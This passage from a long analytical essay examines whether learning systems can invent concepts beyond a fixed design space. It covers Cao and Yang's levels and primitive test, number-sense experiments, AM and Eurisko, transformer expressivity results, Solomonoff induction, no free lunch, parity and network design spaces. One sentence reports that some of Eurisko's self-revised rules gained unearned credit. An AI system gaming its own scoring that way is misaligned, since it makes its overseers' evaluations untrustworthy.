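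To close these gaps, Cao and Yang suggest rewarding systems for introducing useful abstractions, and training them on records of how people arrived at a concept as well as on finished textbooks. A system would also need to keep a lasting store of primitives, dropping those it never reused, and to have verifiers that changed as its vocabulary grew. Cao and Yang allow that some human creativity may depend on having a body or being conscious. They call their framework "primarily diagnostic and conceptual" and offer no experiments.

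### Four levels

Cao and Yang sort systems by how much of the frame they control:

- **L0.** The system answers within a fixed vocabulary and doesn't test and improve its own answers in a loop. They put ordinary chatbots here, including ones that look up documents or use tools.
- **L1.** The system generates candidates, scores them with a fixed verifier and tries to improve on the best. Examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to write and revise programs, and coding agents that run tests on their work.
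- **L2.** The system can add to its vocabulary or search across research plans, but people still supply the kind of task and the standard of success. They place DreamCoder here, which saves recurring pieces of its programs as reusable routines, along with automated laboratories and the AI Scientist, which generates research ideas and writes them up as papers.
- **L3.** The system notices that its concepts are inadequate, invents and keeps better ones, and revises its own standards. Cao and Yang say that no current general AI system clearly reaches this level.

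L2 oddly groups DreamCoder, which adds primitives to its language, with systems that draft research plans in English and may never coin a concept. The ladder also has no obvious place for a system that revises its verifier but keeps its vocabulary. Cao and Yang mention a close example, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a self-modifying agent whose verifier evolves along with it.

They add that larger models, more data and more computing power don't necessarily bring a system closer to L3. The ladder can't establish this claim because it records where systems stand now, not what would move them up.

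### When a new primitive pays for itself

Cao and Yang also give a formal test for whether a new primitive is useful, or "generative" in their terms. Take a family of tasks and a limited search budget. For each task, let before(f) be the length of the shortest solution the system can find within the budget using its old language, and let after(f) be the same thing once the language includes the new primitive. If the system can't find any solution within the budget, the length counts as infinite. The primitive has to meet two conditions:

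- Amortised compression: cost of the primitive + sum of after(f) < sum of before(f), where the sums run over the whole family and the cost is the length of the primitive's definition in the old language.
- Feasibility extension: for at least some tasks, before(f) is infinite and after(f) is finite.

Suppose there are eleven tasks, and the system can find any program of up to 40 symbols but none longer. Ten tasks need programs of 30 symbols each, and the last needs one of 54. The same 12-symbol routine appears twice in each of the 30-symbol programs and four times in the 54-symbol one. Defining a one-symbol name for the routine takes 13 symbols, 12 for the routine and one for the name. After that, each use takes one symbol instead of 12.

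| | Old language | With the named routine |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten easy tasks | 30 | 8 |
| The hard task | 54, so out of reach | 10 |
| Defining the routine | none | 13 |

The new primitive cuts the total for the ten easy tasks from 300 symbols to 13 + 80 = 93. It also cuts the hard task from 54 symbols to 10, which is well within the budget, so the previously infeasible task becomes feasible.

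But the 54-symbol program already existed in the old language, since writing out the routine in full turns the 10-symbol version back into it. The new name therefore changed which programs the search could reach, but not which functions the language could represent. Shorter programs are much easier to find. If the language has 20 symbols, each extra symbol in a program multiplies the number of possibilities by 20. Adding a name raises that factor to 21 but makes the program 44 symbols shorter, so there are far fewer possibilities to search.

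When we apply the test to all eleven tasks, the compression condition becomes too easy to meet. The hard task was out of reach before, so before(f) is infinite for that task, and so is the "before" sum. Any finite total is smaller, so a primitive meets the condition as long as its definition is finite and every task is solvable afterwards. This happens whenever a primitive meets the feasibility condition, which requires at least one task that was previously out of reach.

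This test admits primitives that Cao and Yang want to exclude. Suppose we name the entire 54-symbol program. The definition takes 55 symbols, the hard task now takes one, and the easy tasks still take 300 between them. The total is 356, which is less than the infinite "before" sum, so this primitive passes. But it is only a named answer to one problem, and Cao and Yang say that a primitive must justify its inclusion across a family of problems. The test also excludes primitives they would want to keep. If we add a twelfth task that stays out of reach, the "after" sum is infinite too, and even the 12-symbol routine fails.

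Both problems go away if the compression condition covers only the tasks that were solvable before and remain so. The routine still passes, with 93 symbols against 300. The label fails, because 55 + 300 is more than 300. (One would also want to count it against a primitive if it put an old task out of reach.)

Another problem is harder to repair. The test measures the cost of a primitive by its definition in the old language, so a primitive with no such definition has infinite cost and always fails. Every primitive that passes is therefore an abbreviation for something the system could already express. Such abbreviations can still be important, since mathematicians can define negative numbers as pairs of ordinary ones, and people still found them a great advance. But the formal part of Cao and Yang's case then concerns reachability, while they describe the vocabulary gap as a matter of changing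 the space itself. The test also takes the family of tasks as given, so it can't measure the value of a concept whose best uses nobody can yet state.

### Could a system form the concept of number?

Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen any mathematics. They ask whether it would form the concept of number by itself, add it to its vocabulary and reuse it later. They write that "no current system does this", but cite no experiment or other source for the claim.

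The closest test comes from Kondapaneni and Perona (2020), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*. They trained a network on pairs of computer-generated pictures of small squares. The network had to identify whether a square had been added, a square had been removed, or the squares had only moved between the first picture and the second. It received no information about how many squares there were, and no training picture contained more than three.

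They then looked at how the network represented new pictures internally. Pictures with zero to thirty squares lay along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. Near the start of the line, the pictures fell into separate clumps, which a standard clustering program could pick out without labels. Each of the first several clumps matched one number, from zero to about six. The pattern still appeared in a harder version, where the squares varied in size and contrast so that overall brightness was a poor guide to how many there were.

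This is more than Cao and Yang would lead one to expect, but it isn't quite what they asked for. Adding or removing a square changes the number by one, so tracking quantity helped with the task. All the objects were squares, so we don't know whether the network would have treated three squares and three chairs as having something in common. The researchers also had to run the clustering program and interpret the line as a scale. The network itself made little use of that scale. Beyond three squares, it got steadily worse at recognising what had changed, even though its representation kept quantities up to thirty in order.

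Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks that do use a count. Each network read a row of symbols followed by a signal, then had to produce the same number of response symbols. The researchers used numbers from 1 to 20 without labelling them, and left 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the training. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward, developed a variable that went up with each symbol before the signal and down with each one after it. To check that this variable controlled the output, the researchers transplanted its value from one run into another and looked at whether the network's responses changed to match.

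Small transformers, which have the same basic design as today's language models, solved the task without keeping a count. They recomputed the difference from the whole row at every step. So the same task led to a number variable in one architecture but not in another, which gives some support to Roitblat's remark that a network's structure determines which representations it can derive. However, these transformers had only one or two layers, so we can't infer much from them about large language models.

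Other researchers have found signs of number in networks that were given no numerical task. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* discusses networks that learned only to model unlabelled images, with no reward or feedback. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that an image classifier came to encode the number of objects in photographs, apparently through exposure to ordinary pictures. But these signs may not mean much by themselves. According to *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, units that respond to particular quantities also appear in untrained networks, which nobody would say have the concept of number.

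An older program, AM, came closer to the full request. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM began with elementary concepts about sets and 250 rules of thumb for exploring them. Within an hour it had rediscovered the natural numbers, arithmetic and the unique factorisation of numbers into primes. AM had trouble finding examples of equal collections, so it loosened "equal" to "same size". It then looked for a standard form for collections of the same size and found one by replacing every item with the same mark, so that a collection of five things became a row of five marks. It kept this concept and built on it.

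Lenat had given AM a lot of help by supplying the sets, the idea of equality and the rules for loosening a definition. Elsewhere in their paper, Cao and Yang cite a later reflection by Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown, and conclude that much of AM's success came from its programming language, in which random changes to short programs often produced meaningful mathematics.

Whether learning systems have formed a concept of number on their own depends on what Cao and Yang mean by forming a concept. If it is enough to develop an ordered representation of quantity that nobody taught, systems have done it. If the system must also apply the concept to any kind of object and keep it for unrelated tasks, without help in choosing where to look, I know of no demonstration, and neither Kondapaneni and Perona nor Grant and colleagues claim one. Language models are poor subjects for such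 a test because the text they learn from is full of numbers. It would also be useful to know how well people form the concept without teachers. Kondapaneni and Perona mention hunter-gatherer societies in which people are familiar with the first few numbers but don't count.

### Judging a concept before anyone has used it

Some of AM's rules rated how interesting its discoveries were. Lenat and Brown write in the abstract of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited by its inability to find powerful new rules for the new fields it opened up. This fits Cao and Yang's view that knowing which primitives to keep is a deeper obstacle than producing them. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could revise its own rules, including the ones that judged what was worth pursuing. But some rules then operated in ways that gained them unearned credit.

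Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tried to get a program to learn what is interesting. Their system, FERMAT, builds new definitions from old ones with nine rules. For example, it can turn "y is x times z" into "x divides y" by requiring only that some suitable z exists. Other rules produce conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle. The number of possible definitions is enormous and most are dull, so the researchers had a language model write short programs to score each new concept, and kept improving the programs that led to the best results. These learned scores worked better than hand-written ones in elementary number theory and finite fields.

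The system learned how to search for interesting concepts, but the researchers decided which ones were interesting by using a list of well-known concepts. The system earned one point whenever it produced something on the list, and nothing otherwise. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but a valuable concept unknown to mathematicians would have earned nothing.

Gangloff's results suggest that early judgement may be easier than Cao and Yang fear, at least for theorems. He studied which theorems people single out in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, using three signs: whether contributors marked a theorem as a main result, whether it appeared on a curated list, and whether it had a name. He then tried to predict these choices from features available as soon as a theorem has a proof, such as the length of the statement and the range of subfields the proof draws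 on.

In pairs of theorems from the same subfield, the features ranked the one people had singled out above the one they hadn't 78% of the time for main results and 83% for the other two. Chance would be 50%. Adding information about how often later proofs used each theorem changed these figures by at most 0.3 percentage points. That information alone ranked the singled-out theorem higher only 58% to 63% of the time.

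These results may not extend to new concepts. Mathlib mostly contains established mathematics, and its theorems rest on definitions that mathematicians kept because they had proved useful. A theorem may have a short, elegant statement because someone long ago chose the right definitions. So the features probably reflect some hindsight even when they exclude later use. Gangloff studied theorems, not definitions, and he thinks models haven't yet mastered the leap that produces new premises. His results still show that it is sometimes possible to predict whether people will value an idea without knowing how useful it will turn out to be.

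### Open-endedness as an attainable goal

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues are more optimistic in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They agree that a system trained on a fixed body of data is not enough, but they say the ingredients for open-ended AI "are now in place". They call a system open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable.

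They make this precise by imagining an observer who watches the output and tries to predict later items. Let E(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E(t′, T) < E(t, T). Seeing more of the output makes any later item easier to predict.

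A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to random channels, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended. As training went on, it produced strategies that surprised expert players. The experts could improve by studying these strategies, but later versions of AlphaGo still beat them. The board, the legal moves and the rule for winning never changed, so by Cao and Yang's criteria AlphaGo was searching a fixed frame. A fixed frame can therefore contain enough new strategies to keep the best human players learning.

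However, a system can meet this definition without inventing a concept. Hughes and colleagues say that a person reading Wikipedia in a suitable order might find it open-ended until their memory filled up, but an unchanging set of articles invents nothing. Cao and Yang describe the two approaches as complementary, since Hughes and colleagues look at what a system produces and Cao and Yang look at the operation that produces it.

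Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models trained on broad data, are not open-ended if their training data are fixed, because an observer who had learned to model the data would eventually find nothing new in the output. They admit that such a model may still seem open-ended to people if the subject is broad enough, because no human can model that much data. They also concede that their argument is weaker when the model receives new material in its prompt, because the model might then recombine ideas endlessly if something external checked the results.

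They propose combining foundation models with methods that keep generating new experience. A model could learn by trial and error, criticise and improve its own work, invent tasks of suitable difficulty, or take part in an evolutionary search by varying and selecting ideas. They expect foundation models to guide such a search well because the models have learned what humans find interesting. Gangloff's study gives this some support, since a language model that saw only theorem statements ranked the right one higher 76% to 81% of the time. Cao and Yang could reply that the model has learned today's standards, and that a really new concept might change them.

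The other systems that Hughes and colleagues call open-ended have reached limits or will reach them. AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, showed little that was new after about a month of training. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, will stall once its agents can handle every terrain its settings allow. One would expect such limits from a fixed frame. But AdA's designers found that a larger network and a larger set of tasks each let the agent cope with a wider range of environments, so scale explains at least part of its limit.

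## The reply that a general enough model class excludes almost nothing

Learning theorists accept that a fixed architecture confines a learner but deny that this matters much once the model is large. They replace the notion of a "design space" with questions about which functions the model can represent, how many examples it takes to single out the right one, and whether training finds it. Very small models are badly limited in the functions they can represent.

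### A function that one unit can't compute

A threshold unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is the function of two yes/no inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that some weights w and v and some constant b made a single threshold unit compute exclusive-or. The four possible inputs would then impose four conditions:

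- (0, 0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w + b > 0
- (0, 1) must give 1, so v + b > 0
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w + v + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w + v + 2b > 0, while adding the other two gives w + v + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist. As with the straight line fitted to three points, neither more data nor better training would help.

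Two extra units between the inputs and the output fix the problem. Let h₁ output 1 if x + y − 0.5 > 0, let h₂ output 1 if x + y − 1.5 > 0, and let the final unit output 1 if h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0.

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 16 functions of two yes/no inputs. A single threshold unit can compute 14 of them, all except exclusive-or and its opposite, and a network with two hidden units can compute all 16.

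The designer of this network gives it two hidden units but doesn't decide what they will detect. In the table, h₁ detects that at least one input is 1, and h₂ detects that both are. Training could just as well produce one unit for "x but not y" and another for "y but not x".

### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem extends this to continuous functions. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, such as all inputs between 0 and 1, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. The theorem holds if the network can have as many hidden units as it needs and each unit applies a continuous function that isn't a polynomial to its total.

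Threshold units also work, which is easy to see with a single input. Each hidden unit can add a step up or down at any point, so the network can produce any staircase. For example, the curve y = x² rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. A staircase with 50 levels, each covering 0.02 of that rise, stays within 0.01 of the curve and needs 49 hidden units.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the network, which can depend on the function and on the margin, so no network of a fixed size approximates every continuous function. If we divide the range of each input into ten parts, a staircase needs ten cells for one input, 100 for two, and 10^100 for a hundred. Some functions have enough structure for a much smaller network to approximate them. But if all we know about a function is how steep it can get, no design keeps the network's size from growing exponentially with the number of inputs.

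The theorem also guarantees nothing outside the chosen region. Many networks use units that output zero when their total is negative and the total itself otherwise. If such a network has one input, its output follows a straight line once the input is large enough, so its error in approximating y = x² eventually grows without limit. An objector could fairly say that the designers built in this confinement and that it matters to anyone who wants to extrapolate.

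The theorem also guarantees only that good weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Counting what a finite model leaves out

A real network has a fixed size, so there are functions it can't compute. Consider a network with 1,000 weights of eight bits each. The weights hold 8,000 bits in total, so they have 2^8000 possible settings and the network can compute at most 2^8000 functions. A function of 13 yes/no inputs is a table with 2^13 = 8,192 rows and a 0 or a 1 in each, so there are 2^8192 such functions. The network can compute at most one in 2^192 of these functions, or about one in 6 × 10^57, however the engineers arrange the weights.

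Even a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights excludes nearly all yes/no functions of 41 yes/no inputs. Its weights hold 1.6 trillion bits, but the table for one such function has 2.2 trillion rows, each needing one bit.

The same argument applies to anything with a finite memory, including a library and presumably a brain, so although it seems to prove the objector's point, it doesn't show a limit specific to learning systems. It also doesn't identify any missing function. Nearly all functions of 13 inputs are patternless, meaning they can't be described much more briefly than by writing out the 8,192 rows, and it's hard to see why anyone would want most of them.

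Functions that people want tend to have short descriptions, and many fit easily. For example, parity is the function that equals 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, so with two inputs it is exclusive-or. A network can compute the parity of 13 inputs with 13 hidden units. The first unit detects whether at least one input is 1, the second whether at least two are, and so on. This takes 196 weights, counting the constants.

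So every finite system is confined, but it doesn't follow that the missing functions matter. To show that they do, an objector would have to name a function worth having and prove that the model can't compute it, as we did with exclusive-or and the single unit. Researchers have proved some results of this kind about transformers.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer passes a sequence of tokens through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position gather information from other positions. The positions do this in parallel, so a longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. This suggests that transformers will have trouble with problems that need a long chain of steps, each depending on the last.

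*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The most important class of problems here is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. A transformer that answers in one pass can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ if the number of digits in its calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

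If the transformer calculates with a constant number of digits, it can't do more than circuits without majority gates, and a classic result shows that such circuits can't compute parity for inputs of unlimited length. The transformer is much bigger than the single threshold unit, but in one pass it still has trouble with parity, which is a longer version of the function that the single unit can't compute.

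*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists other problems that transformers probably can't solve in one pass. These include deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, and simulating any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. These limits are not certain because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

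### What intermediate steps add

Most of these limits disappear if the transformer can write intermediate steps before it answers. Language models do this when they produce a chain of thought, since each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. To find the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, a model could write the running parity after each input: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each value after the first is the exclusive-or of the value before it and the current input, and the last value is the answer.

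Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much the transformer gains from a given number of intermediate steps:

| Intermediate steps, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Nothing that needs more than a logarithmic amount of memory |
| In proportion to n | Everything a finite automaton can, and some harder problems, but nothing that needs more memory than an amount proportional to n |
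| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results in the last two rows assume a small change to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention that can pick out particular positions exactly. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, but the text it writes can record everything the machine has done. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to get its position. Then it finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what the machine wrote.

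Later work removes some of the idealisation. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, prove that transformers with softmax attention, the form practical models use, can compute anything a Turing machine can if they write enough intermediate steps. A model can also get more steps by running the same layers repeatedly on its internal state. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer of this sort can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought allows, in the same number of rounds.

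### Does this hold for one fixed model?

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of these proofs describe a family of ever larger models, while a company deploys one model with a fixed context window (the stretch of text the model can process at once). The proofs let the window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the input. For example, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with constant precision can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can if it writes T intermediate steps, but the vectors that represent its tokens have to get longer as the input does.

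What that one model can do then depends on what happens when the text no longer fits:

- If the system replaces older text with a summary, it can do no more than a finite automaton. The window has only finitely many possible contents, and the system remembers nothing else about what it has read. It can't even check whether two strings of unlimited length are the same.
- If the system reads from the front of a queue of text and adds each new token to the back, it has an amount of memory proportional to the input. This works even if the model sees only two tokens at a time.
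- If the model can read from and write to an external memory, the system can compute anything a Turing machine can.

The same weights can therefore be part of a very weak system or a fully general one. Cui and colleagues point out that a system's generality doesn't always come from the model. If the surrounding software can run any Python program, for instance, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model.

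Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that a single transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even when it writes out its steps. This is partly because rounding makes the signals that mark each token's position repeat, and makes small attention weights become zero.

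Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that if you change one token of an input of length n, other than the last, the transformer's output changes by at most

C × (ln n)^(L − 1) / n

where L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the transformer. With two layers, going from a thousand tokens to a million makes this bound 500 times smaller. Suppose the model's preferred next token always has to beat the runner-up by some fixed margin. For a long enough input, changing one token has too little effect to overcome that margin, so the model writes the same first token as before. The same then applies to the second token, and to every one after that. But in parity, changing a single input always reverses the right answer, so the model must get one of the two cases wrong.

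An agent doesn't have this limitation. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as finite-precision transformers that run in a loop with a memory and simple tools, and prove that for any Turing machine there is an agent that reproduces its results.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so we can't use them to predict whether a real model will fail at a thousand tokens or a million. They are also about how much memory and how many steps a computation needs. People have trouble multiplying long numbers without paper, but we don't usually conclude from this that they can't have new ideas.

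The results about memory also affect the original argument's assumption that each setting of the weights makes the system compute one function. This is still true of a model with an external memory if we count the memory's contents as part of the input, but the function may then be that of a general-purpose computer, which runs whatever program it is given. The designers of such a computer specified its possible programs only in the sense that the inventors of the alphabet specified every book. The objector can reply that someone still has to write the program.

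### A learner that considers every computable hypothesis

The extreme version of the learning theorist's reply is Solomonoff induction, the scheme from the argument about dark matter that considers every computable hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff invented it in the 1960s. Fix a general-purpose programming language in which programs are strings of bits and no program is the beginning of another. A learner sees a sequence of bits and has to predict the next one. It gives each program p a weight of 2^(−length of p), so every extra bit halves the weight. For any sequence x, let

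M(x) = the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) / M(x). In effect, the learner averages the predictions of every program that agrees with the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs.

This learner can make only a limited number of errors if a program generates the data. Suppose the program is K bits long. It always agrees with the data, so M never falls below 2^(−K). But whenever the learner gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, M falls by at least half. Since M starts at no more than 1, this can happen at most K times. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the learner will fail to favour the right bit at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends.

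A similar result holds for partly random data. If a program K bits long computes the true probabilities, a version of the learner that uses probabilistic hypotheses has an expected total squared error of at most K × ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 K, over the whole infinite sequence.

No computer can run this learner in full, because calculating M would require knowing which programs ever produce the data, and no algorithm can determine that in general. No computable method can give the same guarantee either. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of the bit it favours. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

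So no program can learn every computable sequence. This limit holds whatever architecture designers choose, and it applies to people too if everything they do is computable. Roli and colleagues deny that everything people do is computable. Solomonoff's learner doesn't refute this view, because its hypothesis space contains only what a computer can express.

The designers still have some influence, because they choose the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. The choice here affects the weight the learner gives each hypothesis, but not which hypotheses are available to it.

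### Representable but not reachable

An objector can accept all this and still reply that a function a model can represent is no use unless training finds it. Solomonoff's learner, for example, has the widest hypothesis space possible for a computer, but nobody can run it. Cui and colleagues likewise note that Turing-completeness doesn't settle whether a transformer can acquire a solution or use it reliably.

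The three sources of error from the beginning of the discussion help to locate the disagreement. Let R(f) be the expected error of a function f on new data. Let f* be the best of all possible functions, let g be the best function in the hypothesis space, let ĝ be the function in that space that fits the training data best, and let h be the function that training actually produces. Then

R(h) − R(f*) = [R(g) − R(f*)] + [R(ĝ) − R(g)] + [R(h) − R(ĝ)]

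This holds because the middle terms cancel. The brackets are the approximation error, the statistical error (also called the estimation error) and the optimisation error. The optimisation error can be negative, because a function that fits the training data less well sometimes does better on new data.

Universal approximation and the results on transformers concern only the approximation error. Adding functions to the hypothesis space can't increase that error, but it can easily increase the other errors. For example, the space of all 65,536 functions of four yes/no inputs has no approximation error. But if a learner has seen the right answers for 12 of the 16 possible inputs, 2^4 = 16 functions still fit perfectly. On each of the four remaining inputs, eight of these functions output 1 and eight output 0, so a learner with nothing else to go on can only guess.

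### No free lunch

This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. The textbook section *Limitations* states the theorem for any training set and any two predictors that give definite answers. Among the functions that agree with the training set, each predictor does better than the other on unseen cases for the same number of functions. This holds even if one of them guesses at random. If all functions are equally likely, no predictor is better than any other.

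The theorem does support part of the objection. The data can't supply all of a learner's inductive bias, and in practice engineers supply a good deal of it. Anyone who claims that a system learned something "from data alone" is leaving out the bias that didn't come from the data.

But the theorem doesn't show that learning is impossible, or that engineers' choices keep good ideas out of reach. It treats all functions as equally likely, and nearly all of them are patternless. *Limitations* concludes that learning works because the world does have patterns. The theorem also applies to every learner, so it can't be what separates people from machines. And a learner can have a bias without excluding anything. Solomonoff's learner strongly favors short programs but gives some weight to every program.

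### Parity and the failure to generalise

Real learners have biases, but these may not suit the problem. Clark and Thornton (1993), in *Trading Spaces*, illustrate this with parity. In the table for three inputs, if you know the values of only one or two inputs, the output is 1 exactly half the time. The pattern appears only when you consider all three together. Clark and Thornton contrast regularities like this, which appear only after some recoding of the data, with those visible in the raw frequencies.

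They trained networks on the parity of four inputs, using 12 of the 16 cases and holding back four at random. They did this 32 times with a wide range of internal architectures. The error on the training cases typically fell to zero, usually within 1,000 passes through the data. The error on the other four cases never got much better than chance.

Clark and Thornton say they aren't asking whether the network can represent the solution. Four hidden units are enough for that, and the optimiser fitted the training cases easily. For networks of that size or larger, the failure was therefore almost entirely statistical error. This error may arise because changing any one input reverses the parity, so the cases most similar to an unseen case all have the opposite answer. Assuming that similar inputs have similar outputs is usually sensible, but here it produces wrong answers.

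The experiment doesn't show that 12 cases are too few for every learner. A learner could instead prefer functions that depend only on how many inputs are 1. That number ranges from 0 to 4, so there are 32 such functions. There are 1,820 ways to hold back four cases, and in all but two of them this learner would get every unseen case right, except possibly those with no 1s or all 1s. An engineer could build in this preference without having parity in mind, because a majority vote also depends only on the number of 1s.

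With more inputs, parity can also make the optimiser fail. Suppose the output is the parity of 50 inputs out of 100, and the learner has to find out which 50. Any wrong choice, even one that gets only one input wrong, gives the right output for exactly half of all possible input combinations. A nearly correct choice scores no better than any other wrong one, so a method that improves by small steps, like gradient descent, has almost nothing to guide it. The robot in Roli and colleagues' coconut example has the same problem.

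However, ordinary algebra solves this problem easily. Each example is an equation about which inputs count, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If the examples contain no errors, slightly more than 100 random ones are usually enough to find the answer. The hypothesis space and the data are the same for both methods. So whether a function is reachable depends on the search method as well as the architecture, and one method's failure isn't evidence about the others.

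### Changing the representation

Whether parity is difficult depends on how the inputs are described. *Limitations* has an example with three yes/no inputs x, y and z. The same cases can be described with three other features: a is the parity of x, y and z, b is the exclusive-or of x and y, and c is the exclusive-or of y and z. Parity is now trivial because it is just a, but y, an input in the first description, has become the parity of a, b and c. Neither description is simpler in itself, so a learner that prefers simple hypotheses will prefer different ones depending on which features it receives.

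This gives the objector a better argument than the claim about hypothesis spaces. If people choose features that make a problem easy, they may have solved most of it themselves. Clark and Thornton make a similar point about backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust each weight. In their view, learning this way succeeds only if the architecture the user has fixed can express the necessary recoding and gradient descent can find it.

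They don't think a better algorithm would be enough, because the number of possible recodings is infinite and no method could search through them reliably in a realistic time. They think many real problems resemble parity in depending on relations between inputs, though real problems usually leave some trace in the raw frequencies. One of their examples is a simulated robot that has to approach small objects and avoid large ones. A small object nearby can look as wide as a large one far away, so the robot has to learn the ratio of apparent width to apparent closeness.

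Clark and Thornton's solution is to learn in stages, so that each stage provides new features for the next. They imagine a learner that is given the numbers and suits of the cards in two poker hands and has to predict which hand wins. It can only subtract two values and check whether values are equal. In a sorted hand, the cards form a straight if each is one higher than the last, so a few subtractions and one comparison make a detector for straights. A few more comparisons make a detector for two pairs. With both detectors, the learner needs only one more comparison to recognise a straight that beats two pairs.

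The running parities work in the same way. They reduce the learner's task to learning the exclusive-or of two bits, which has four cases, but only if someone thinks to include them in the training examples.

A study by Jeffrey Elman, which Clark and Thornton discuss, shows how this help can be less direct. Elman's network couldn't learn an artificial grammar from a full mixture of simple and complex sentences, but it succeeded when he began with the simple ones and added the complex ones in batches. It also succeeded on the unsorted mixture when its memory initially covered only three or four words and then gradually lengthened. The short memory hid the relations between distant words until the network had learned simpler relations. Nobody had to sort the sentences for this second method, but Elman still chose to lengthen the memory.

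## Why critics call the claim vague

Critics complain that supporters of the design-space objection don't say what lies outside the space, or in what sense a system "cannot" get there. A theorem about transformers specifies a problem and a kind of model, so anyone can check whether it applies to a given case. Supporters of the objection seldom specify either. They also use "design space" without the exact meaning it has in some other fields.

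### Design spaces with exact boundaries

In engineering, a design space is the range of designs you get by choosing some variables and setting limits on each. If a beam can be 10 to 30 cm wide and 20 to 60 cm deep, a beam 25 cm wide and 50 cm deep is in the space, but one 70 cm deep is not.

Researchers who automate the design of neural networks use the phrase in nearly the same way. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, say that a design space needs a set of variables that together determine an architecture completely, and a set of allowed values for each variable. They contrast this with a "model family", all the networks built in a certain style, which is usually too loosely specified to study. Two of their design spaces came from the same family and differed only in the allowed values, yet one seemed to contain clearly better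 networks, mostly because more of them were large.

*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) has a space small enough to count by hand. Its architectures repeat a unit with four nodes joined by six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 architectures. Some operations do nothing or cut the connection, so different descriptions can produce the same network. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) puts the number of distinct networks at 6,466. A unit with five nodes is outside the space, so no search of the space will find one. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, built a larger space of about 423,000 distinct architectures and trained them, so other researchers can look up how well each one performs.

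People can redraw a design space, and a smaller space can be just as good, or better on average. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) began with roughly 10^18 possible networks. They then added restrictions and trained samples of 500 networks to see how each one affected the errors. Making all four stages of the network share one of the settings hardly changed the errors, but ruling out networks whose later stages were narrower than their earlier ones lowered the errors substantially.

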